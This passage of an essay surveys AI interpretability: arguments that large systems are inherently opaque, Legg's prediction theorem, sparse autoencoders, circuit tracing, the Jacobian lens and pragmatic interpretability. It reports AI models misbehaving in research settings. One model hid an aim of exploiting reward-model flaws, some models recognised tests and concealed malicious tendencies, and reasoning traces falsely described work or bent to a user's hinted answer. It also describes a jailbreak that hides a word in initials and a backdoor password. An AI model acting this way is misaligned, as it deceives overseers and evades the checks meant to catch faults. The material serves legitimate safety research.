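In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. He finds it plausible that a probabilistic program would need far fewer unlabelled numbers than a neural network to solve the same problem. A program with 5 is obviously easier to interpret than a network with 5,000. A program with a trillion may still be easier, in some literal sense, than a network with a quadrillion, but nobody can interpret either. He would have preferred a title saying that logical and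 probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. Today's probabilistic programs typically have a handful of numbers that people can interpret. Byrnes expects that at the scale of general AI they would have billions of unlabelled nodes, but nobody has built one that large.

### Is the world to blame, or the method?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a broader case in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). The title plays on "giant inscrutable matrices", a phrase Yudkowsky and his readers often use for the blocks of numbers in a trained network.

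1a3orn doubts that anyone will find a better alternative to neural networks. Every intelligent animal has a brain made of very many simple, similar units connected together. Engineers spent decades trying to do without such units, and then simple neural networks overtook their specialised programs within a few years. 1a3orn thinks networks on ordinary computers are the easiest to study of all the systems of this kind known to be possible. Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight in it, while measuring the strength of even one connection in living brain tissue could be a massive undertaking. Brain cells also fire at their own times instead of in step, which makes them harder to study.

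Octopuses and mammals became intelligent separately, but both had inherited nerve cells, so they are weak evidence about intelligence made from anything else. 1a3orn accepts that none of this amounts to proof.

1a3orn also argues that networks are hard to read because of their subject matter. 1a3orn thinks it obvious that a completely different kind of model would be no simpler than OpenAI's GPT-4 if it were trained on all human text until it predicted that text equally well. People write about things that exist, things that might exist and things that couldn't, and a model has to represent nearly all of them to predict the text that well.

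This is plausible for text, but people have also produced opaque systems for very simple jobs. Thompson's evolved circuit only had to tell two tones apart, yet he never fully explained how it worked. An engineer with a clock could have told them apart by counting cycles, in a design that other engineers could read. The weights of the trained braking controller were also unreadable, although a one-line written rule does the same job. So some of the difficulty must come from how people made these systems, and 1a3orn offers no way to tell how much.

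1a3orn is nevertheless optimistic about reading networks, and argues that nothing is inscrutable in itself. An astronomer in 1600 would have been wrong to despair of Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, because Johannes Kepler used them to discover the laws of planetary motion. One reply is that this optimism undercuts the claim that no readable alternative exists. If researchers one day decoded a network completely and wrote down everything it computes in terms that people can follow, they could turn that description into a readable program that would do whatever the network did.

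1a3orn could accept this and still insist that nobody could have written the program without training a network first. The program's usefulness would also depend on its length. Kepler's laws let astronomers replace the tables with one ellipse per planet. Six numbers describe each orbit and the planet's place on it, so the six planets then known needed 36. Nobody knows whether the contents of a language model can be compressed that much.

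The first comment on Zack M. Davis's *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) argues at length that an AI's builders can't understand and verify it. In a prologue to the essay, Davis imagined serious researchers who understand how every part of the human brain works and can write code that does the same work "in pure form". The commenter thought that anyone who hopes for this has not learned the core lessons of deep learning.

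The commenter's main example is office software. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, has pointed out that Microsoft Windows and Office together contain about 400 million lines of code, and he blames bad engineering. TeX, a program for typesetting books, does much of what Microsoft Word does with a tiny fraction of the code. The commenter used to agree with Kay but came to think that TeX is small because its users have to learn and follow its rules. Word's users hate learning rules and want to put a spreadsheet or a picture wherever they like, so Word's programmers had to provide for all of it. An AI has to deal with even more possibilities, so its complexity is necessary. The commenter thinks the only short description of a language model is how to train it, and the rest is a giant collection of facts, habits and special cases.

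The commenter argues that a few simple laws of physics would not be enough to derive the special cases, because a program that reproduced the universe would also need the exact state in which everything began, and that state would take an enormous amount of space to store. Chemistry, for example, explains why a certain additive turns rubber black, but not why manufacturers chose that additive.

The commenter also notes that 400 million is about the number of weights in a small early GPT model, and does not think this is a coincidence. The match is poor evidence, because developers choose how many weights a network has, and GPT-3 has over 400 times that many. There is also no particular reason to equate a weight with a line of code.

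One reply pointed out another problem with using Word as an example. People could write it because the same few ideas, such as standard ways of storing and reading text, recur throughout the program. Somebody who understands those ideas can go to one part of it, learn its local oddities and change it. Nobody can do this with an arbitrary part of a large language model. Word may show that an enormous program is sometimes necessary, but people can still work on it in pieces.

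Another reply mentioned that researchers have found clean mathematical structure in small parts of trained networks. The commenter accepted that people can understand particular things inside a network, but said some networks may have no organising principle that fits into fewer than 500 million numbers. The commenter mainly objected to the belief that people could have had a far more legible AI if they had listened to the right advice.

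The commenter still thinks safety is achievable, but with looser guarantees than engineers have for a rocket, whose position they can calculate for every moment of its flight. Builders might know only that a system will end up somewhere in an acceptable region. The person who replied found the argument alarming because it implies that people will never understand AI well enough to feel safe with something more intelligent than themselves.

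### A theorem about prediction

The case so far rests on examples and on intuitions about size. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved an exact result in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which studies programs that predict endless sequences of zeros and ones.

A predictor reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It can *learn to predict* a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The sequence 010101… never ends but has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg gives his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so the result doesn't depend on slow computers or a shortage of examples.

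He first shows how to defeat any predictor p. Ask p for a guess before it has seen anything, and make the first digit the opposite of that guess. Show p this digit, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite. In symbols,

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂),

and so on. The predictor is wrong every time. Suppose, for example, that p guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It begins with 0, so the first digit is 1. Now 1 is more common, p guesses 1, and the second digit is 0. That makes a tie, so p guesses 0 and the third digit is 1. The result is 101010…, which a child could continue, but p never gets a single digit right.

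To write out this sequence, a program needs a copy of p and a few instructions for running p and reversing its answers. Say those instructions take c bits, and write K(p) for the complexity of p. The complexity of the sequence is then at most K(p) + c. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence whose complexity is n or less. It cannot learn this one, so the complexity of this one must be greater than n. Therefore K(p) + c > n, which means that

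K(p) > n − c.

The constant c does not depend on the predictor or on n. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long.

Legg's theorem does not prove that AI will inevitably become harder to interpret as it improves, though one participant in the debate over Byrnes's dilemma cited it as evidence for this and as much of the reason why MIRI's efforts failed. Legg measures complexity by length, and a long text can be readable. An encyclopaedia can't be cut to one page without losing nearly all its facts, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can look up tyres in it. The theorem applies equally to an encyclopaedia and to an unreadable file whose shortest description is the same length.

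Legg's own proofs include a predictor that is roughly the required length and that a person can understand. It runs every program of up to n bits side by side. Some of these programs never stop producing digits, and the designer builds their number, h, into the predictor. At each step the predictor waits until h programs have written enough digits, picks one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next digit. Eventually only the programs that never stop are still producing digits, and from then on the predictor can identify the right sequence. The method can be described in a paragraph because nearly all of the predictor's length is the number h, which takes about n bits to write down.

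Such a predictor may be impossible to verify, even for someone who understands exactly how it works. No general method can calculate h. Legg also proved that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a size beyond which nobody can prove that a given predictor has this ability, even when it does. If such a proof existed for some large n, a program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The program would need to contain only the axioms, the search instructions and the number n, which takes up roughly log₂ n bits. But the predictor it printed would have a complexity of about n, far more than the program's length, which is impossible. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text.

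However, no builder needs a machine that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion random digits followed by zeros forever, though the sequence is vastly more complex than the program. Legg also showed that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor will learn any sequence if some program can write its first n digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large. After n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then guesses the next digit from the first program on a fixed list whose output matches the digits so far. So the theorem does not show that an AI must be complex if the events it has to predict come from processes that run reasonably fast.

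The short predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 digits it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps for one guess. A real machine has to store much of what it has learned, because it has no time to work everything out again. Legg notes that his argument also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. On a measure that adds time to length, a powerful predictor must be long or slow, so an AI that has to act quickly will probably be long. Whether people could read it would depend on how it was organised.

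### Knowledge that looks like noise

Wyeth argues that the organisation itself would become unreadable, though he calls his essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support. He pictures the ideal written AI as a clean program with careful comments explaining each rule. He thinks a fairly short program for intelligence could exist, but it would learn and modify itself, and he expects it would eventually look like noise.

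One of Wyeth's reasons is compression. A program can use any simple pattern in a file to make the file shorter, so a file that is already as short as possible has no such patterns left and looks random. Wyeth suggests that understanding is a form of compression. If so, a machine that understood the world deeply would have packed its knowledge into something that looks like white noise from outside, although the right machine could run it.

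Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. A commenter on the essay explained that the faster programs save time by looking up stored answers instead of doing long calculations. Wyeth takes this as a further sign that programs become more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible.

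The argument from compression depends on how much the machine compresses information. A designer who wanted a readable machine could leave some patterns in place and accept that it would need more storage. Compression also doesn't seem to explain why Thompson's circuit was so hard to read. The circuit included cells it did not need, so it could have been smaller, and it still baffled him. If trained networks are also not fully compressed, they contain patterns that better methods might find.

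Wyeth thinks that starting from a short program may make an AI no safer once the program has turned itself into noise. Even the objective may be unclear. In the first stage of training a language model, developers adjust it only to give a high probability to the next piece of text, but the finished model may be directed at something else. In this problem, called *inner optimisation*, the learned content itself searches for ways to reach an objective that nobody wrote down. Wyeth suspects that the simplest programs for intelligence would have the same problem.

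He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to make AI safer, because builders could choose more wisely what the program optimises. Others would accept an unreadable world model as long as the goals stayed readable. One commenter gave *Pascal's mugging* as an example of a failure that understanding can prevent. In it, somebody gets what they want by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary, and an AI whose probabilities stay within suitable bounds can't fall for it. The same commenter warned that understanding an AI often just means knowing how it will kill you.

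### Would a complete explanation be an expert system?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) offers a proof that nobody can fully explain a large language model (LLM) such as GPT-3.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that somebody could fully explain an LLM. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the LLM does for every input. These rules would be equivalent to an *expert system*, the kind of program that engineers wrote in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. But expert systems have turned out to be weaker than LLMs, so the rules cannot describe everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption.

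The proof needs a fact about all the readable rules that could exist, but the historical record covers only the rules that people managed to write. Forty years of disappointing results suggest that interviewing specialists is a poor way to find the rules, though there may still be rules to find. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet in 1990 somebody could have argued in the same way that no written program would ever match him, because all chess programs were weaker than he was.

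Cheng discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on his blade, the gap between the bones and much else. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, but says that nobody could produce it in practice. A finite list of if-then rules would also describe an LLM completely, because it runs on a digital computer and accepts a limited amount of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a list that covered only the inputs of exactly ten words would have about 10⁴⁷ lines. A person could read any one line, but the list would be useless. The important question is whether a far shorter set of rules would be enough, and the record of expert systems cannot settle it.

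Cheng also argues that language, logic and mathematics are discrete, while an LLM's internal quantities are continuous and all affect one another, so any description in words loses something. But a formula can cover a continuous range exactly. For example, the braking rule v²/(2a) gives the right distance for every speed.

Even readable rules might not amount to an explanation. The commenter on Davis's essay remembers expert systems as famously inscrutable. People could see what the program did in each state, but there was often no answer to why it did that.

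Even if Cheng's proof worked, it would not support a claim as strong as the one in the title. If no set of readable rules covers everything an LLM does, every explanation leaves something out. But the missing part might be trivial, and the part people can explain might go far beyond anything an expert system could do. Cheng does see value in partial explanations, which can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

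Cheng thinks machines could not supply the explanation. Cheng argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents an LLM from fully explaining itself, and that if a larger system explained the LLM, somebody would have to explain the larger system. But Gödel's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove, and it does not stop a program from describing itself. As an exercise, programmers write programs that print their own complete source code. People also wouldn't need to understand the larger system if they could check its explanation.

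Cheng contrasts this argument with a 2025 "complexity gap theorem", under which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. This claim is weaker and much easier to defend, because a simpler program that matched the model on every input would be a shorter version of the model, which would then be less complex than assumed. Like Legg's theorem, it limits length, so it does not rule out a readable explanation as long as the model's shortest description.

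A shorter explanation might rarely be wrong, but its few errors can still matter. Suppose a bank's model approves loans by a simple rule, but also approves anyone who enters a secret password of 100 random bits. An explanation that omits the password is wrong for only about one in 10³⁰ possible entries. An auditor who tried random entries would almost certainly never find the exception, but the person who planted it could use it immediately.

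## The case for reading trained networks after training

An auditor who could read the bank's network would not have to find the password by chance, because the weights must contain something that checks for it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover the computation inside a trained network. Its supporters accept that nobody designed the network in detail, but they think people can still work out how it functions, much as biologists did with living cells.

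Dario Amodei, who had questioned Yudkowsky about opaque components in 2013, made the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), when he was running Anthropic. He worried that training could produce a system that deceives people, and thought that watching its behaviour would be an unreliable way to find out, like looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Engineers who could see inside the system might catch the deceit. They might also be able to block all *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, instead of finding them one at a time.

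Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of faults. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would have bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He feared this might be too late, because he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. In one encouraging experiment, a team deliberately put a fault into a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

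Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers can repeat any experiment on a network as often as they like, which biologists can't do with an animal. It also offers a guess that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so the slow progress to date may mean little. Neither Goodfire nor Amodei is a neutral judge, since Goodfire's business is interpretability and Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it.

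### Why one neuron has several meanings

The obvious way to read a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. Between 2014 and 2020, this worked for parts of networks that recognise images. Researchers found a neuron that detected cars, partly by using input from neurons that detected wheels in the area below. Amodei's colleagues then studied language models and found that a few neurons had clear meanings, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

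The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts: cars, cats and contracts. It can give each concept its own combination of activity in the two neurons:

cars = (1, 0), cats = (−½, √3/2), contracts = (−½, −√3/2).

On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a unit in the next layer multiplies the current activity by that concept's arrow, number by number, and adds up the results. If the text is about cars, the activity is (1, 0), and the totals are 1 for cars and −½ for each of the others. Each unit outputs zero when its total is negative, so only the unit for cars is active. But someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it reacted to all three concepts.

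Concepts represented this way interfere with each other when they appear together. If a text is about cats and contracts at once, the activity is (−1, 0), and each of the two concepts scores only ½. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in ordinary text. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more arrows than neurons, with very little interference between them.

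### Extracting features with a sparse dictionary

If the concepts correspond to arrows, researchers need to find the arrows. They call each one a *feature*, a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name. One method is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a long list, or dictionary, of arrows d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. It describes the activity x of the original network as a sum of these arrows, each multiplied by a strength f that can't be negative. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this quantity small:

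‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the description fits. The second penalises the use of features, at a rate λ that the researcher chooses. In the example above, (1, 0) can be described as 1 × cars or as 2 × cars + 1 × cats + 1 × contracts, because the three arrows add up to zero. Both descriptions fit perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

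To name a feature, a person or another AI system looks at the passages of text that activate it most. Amodei mentions a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also change a feature's strength. When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in its language model Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them. It is also uncertain how closely the features match the network's own units of computation, since a different λ or a larger dictionary can produce different features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for such methods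 among the field's unsolved problems.

### Linking features into circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used a variant of the dictionary method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. This variant learns to reproduce the neurons' output from their input, so its features can replace the neurons. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons with 30 million features and called the result a *replacement model*.

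For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew these contributions as a graph, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. A set of connected features that carries out an identifiable computation is called a *circuit*.

To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it took two steps: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and those combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model may also have used a memorised association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

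Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the Texas features only accompanied the answer without helping to cause it. There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasoned and used a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths of this kind for almost every prompt they studied.

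### How a model adds 36 and 59

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by starting with the units. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens. The method is easy to prove correct for numbers of any length, because carrying only replaces ten in one column with one in the next.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method to add 36 and 59, with two paths through the network. One path estimates the size of the answer. It has features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and these lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two paths in effect selects the number near 92 that ends in 5, which is 95.

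This needs no carrying. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. The graph shows that it was close enough for 36 and 59, but not that it always will be. Someone could try every pair of two-digit numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues did plot how features responded to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. But there are 10²⁴ pairs of numbers with up to twelve digits, which is too many to try, so an engineer would need to know how the estimate works.

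When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Its explanations imitate those that people write, much as the second model in Lipton's example learned to sound like a human player.

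The table feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. They had found a part that does the same job in different contexts, but they could not explain how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

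Such a computation can be described in more than one way. Goodfire cites a study in which language models stored numbers along a helix and added them by rotation. This may be compatible with a table of last digits, since turning a dial numbered 0 to 9 from 0 by six steps and then by nine ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. If so, a person could correctly describe what a network does without knowing how its parts do it.

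### What a model writes before it answers

People can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the steps that many language models write down before giving an answer. Anyone can understand it without special tools. But the written steps are part of the model's output, and they may not be the ones that led to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, the model had to find √0.64, and the graph indicated that it had worked out the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no trace of a calculation. In the third, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from that answer to a cosine of 0.8, since 5 × 0.8 = 4, and presented the result as ordinary working.

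The researchers then changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's written steps changed to reach whatever answer the user suggested, but the model still got the square root right. Anyone can run this second kind of test without looking inside the model, but they first have to suspect that the hint is influencing it.

A model's written reasoning is most likely to be informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A person multiplying two large numbers on paper needs the intermediate results, and a model at the limit of its ability may depend on its text in the same way. If the model can do the task without writing anything, the text may have no effect on the answer. The model may also make up its reasoning when it can't do the task at all, as with the cosine.

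Developers can also weaken this source of evidence. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to produce good-looking text regardless of what it is computing. Later models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. So even if developers can follow one model's reasoning, they can't assume that the next model's will be as useful.

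### Words the model does not write

A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but has not. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. They take the activity h at some layer ℓ of the network and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the activity at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

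J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

The result is a table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activity by its table translates the activity into the form used at the final layer, where the model's own weights turn it into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write. Averaging separates concepts the model could express in many situations from those that happen to affect its next word.

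In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Halfway through, the lens picked out "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the text. In another, the model had to think of a sport. Just before it answered, the lens picked out "soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

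Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens can find the *J-space*. These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the activity for various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% or 7% of the total, and the rest. When they swapped the J-space part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

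The lens has also been useful for finding faults. In safety tests, it sometimes picked out "fake" and "fictional" when the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested. After the researchers removed those patterns, the model could show malicious tendencies it had not shown before. In a model trained to write harmful code, the lens picked out "secretly" and "trick". Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which gives the technique some outside support.

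However, Anthropic notes in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, such as writing fluently or recalling simple facts. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the story took place. The model was using information that the lens could not detect. Gurnee and colleagues found that complex reasoning depends heavily on the J-space, so a deliberate plan might well appear there, but a harmful habit might not.

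The lens also works mainly with concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Anthropic's target year is now less than three months away. Its researchers can detect some problems in some models, which is progress since 2025, but these results don't amount to reliable detection of most problems.

### How much has anybody explained?

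Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model did not match the original exactly, so each graph represented the difference with "error nodes" that nobody could interpret. The method also did not explain the work of the network's *attention* layers, which move information from one part of a text to another.

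Anthropic's researchers ran into this limit when they studied a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in the initials of four harmless ones. The model spelled out the word letter by letter without ever representing it as a whole, so nothing triggered a refusal. It began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that the new sentence mattered, so the researchers predicted that the jailbreak would work better if the user banned punctuation. The ban helped somewhat, but the main mechanism turned out to run through attention, which the graph could not trace. The graph also could not show why the features for refusal had stayed inactive at first. The researchers have since extended the method to cover some of what attention does.

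A full explanation is easier to imagine for a small network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained networks on simple algorithmic tasks and tried to translate them automatically into programs in the language Python. Adding two numbers in binary shows how this can work. A network that reads the digits a and b from right to left needs to remember only whether there is a carry, c. It might store this as a value near 0.1 or 0.9. A program can sort the stored values into two groups, record what follows from each combination of a, b and c, and find the rule:

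- the next digit of the answer is 1 if a + b + c is odd, and 0 otherwise
- the next carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, and 0 otherwise

There are only eight combinations, so a person can check them all, and the result holds for numbers of any length. The translation turns an opaque network into a transparent program. This approach suits networks that have settled into a few distinct states. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program-writing methods to attention.

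Even small networks can be hard to explain, though. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a collection of networks that perform algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

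ARC wanted a complete account, a much stricter standard than the partial insight that satisfied Lindsey and colleagues. A large network might also be easier to read in some respects, because it has more room to represent concepts separately. But ARC's network, like Thompson's evolved circuit, is hard to explain even though it is small and its task is simple.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

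Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that reading a network's internals was the only reliable way to tell whether it was deceiving people. The argument was that an advanced AI could fake its words much more easily than its thoughts. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind.

Nanda thinks people held interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. They rejected the tests because a clever system could fool them, but they didn't ask how interpretability could fail. Its tools miss some features and mislabel others. Researchers have no known correct account of a large network to check their findings against, so they can't measure how much they have got right. Networks also seem to contain many odd, rarely used rules and half-learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure.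 Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he isn't sure. A capable enough AI might even arrange its computations so that the tools couldn't read them.

Nanda does not recommend giving up. Interpretability can be one of several safeguards, and even a weak detector is valuable if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. A *probe*, a simple formula for detecting one known pattern of activity, takes very little compute to run. It could check every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a test that needs more compute. Nanda was unsure about his forecast, because large numbers of AIs doing research might one day achieve what human researchers could not. Later that year, he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

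His team changed direction accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a measurable task connected to safety and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought. They should develop something more elaborate only if those fail. It still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a practical test at the end. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that recognised when people were testing it. In that work, the simple method of adding a pattern to the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods.

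One critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can hardly ever predict what a major discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. A rule that favours projects with a foreseeable use within ten years would have excluded their work.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), argues that the new approach puts its researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a network's internals but compete with people who don't. And if improvement on the chosen task decides which projects survive, researchers gradually stop asking whether anyone learned something about the network. Yogesh's example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activity in words. The method may be useful, but it doesn't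 explain the network. Its developers warn that the descriptions can include structure that isn't there, and that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activity.

The addition study supports Yogesh's side to some extent. A pocket calculator adds better than Claude, and finding the two paths did not improve any safety measure. Yet the study produced unusually clear evidence that a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, which matters to anyone who relies on such accounts. Practical tests, however, can expose a mistaken theory, and the ambitious researchers have had trouble finding other tests that can. Both camps study networks as they are, while other researchers would rather train networks to be readable.

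### Finding a fault and showing there is none

Interpretability has worked best for confirming faults that people already suspected. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training. The reward model supposedly gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem, and to recipes that included chocolate. The model they examined had also learned to hide its aim of exploiting these flaws when asked about it.

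Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the reward model's flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. When they suppressed it along with related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%, which is good evidence that the hidden aim affected the model's behaviour. They did not need to understand the rest of the network to get this evidence.

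An audit that found no faults would mean much less. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and an audit catches 90% of faults and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If the audit actually catches only 30%, the chance is about 7%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for faults they planted, but they don't know whether it applies to faults that nobody planted or imagined. The chocolate habit, for example, depended mostly on direct connections between recipes and chocolate, and only weakly on the features for the hidden aim, so an auditor who looked only for the aim could have missed most of it.

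Nanda asked whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a network before they could rule out deception. A commenter suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a network could build a system from that part alone, leaving out the rest and anything hidden in it. They would then not have to prove that the original network was harmless.

Another commenter agreed in principle but thought no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a network it covered. Nanda doubted that a reconstruction would leave out the unknown part. It still contains exact numerical strengths, which might carry information missing from the features' names, and some features may not mean quite what people think. He also worried that thousands of small rules could each make sense alone but do something unexpected together. A proof of safety would have to cover those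 combinations as well as the individual rules.

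## The case for training networks to be readable

In a finished network, many concepts share the same neurons, and people who study the network have to separate them. Some researchers would rather change the training so that there is less to separate. The network would still learn from data, but its developers would restrict the form its knowledge can take.

Bryon Aragam, a researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, says people can build the biggest and deepest network they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning" (quoted in Robinson, 2026, *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). He says the general view when he entered the field was that this was impossible.

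One of Aragam's methods concerns cause and effect. A network that only learns to predict may treat a fire as a sign that the smoke alarm will sound, and the alarm as a sign of fire, without representing which one causes the other. Aragam and his colleagues add a penalty for such loops during training. If the two links have strengths a and b, a penalty proportional to a²b² is zero only when a or b is zero, so the network has to drop one of the links, although the penalty doesn't determine which direction is right.

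In more recent work, Aragam and others add a small "context module" to an already trained model, because retraining it could take months or years. That is sensible, but it means they add interpretability only after training. Training language models from scratch under restrictions tests his claim better, and OpenAI and Guide Labs have both done this.

### Making connections scarce

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that nearly all their weights were zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection.

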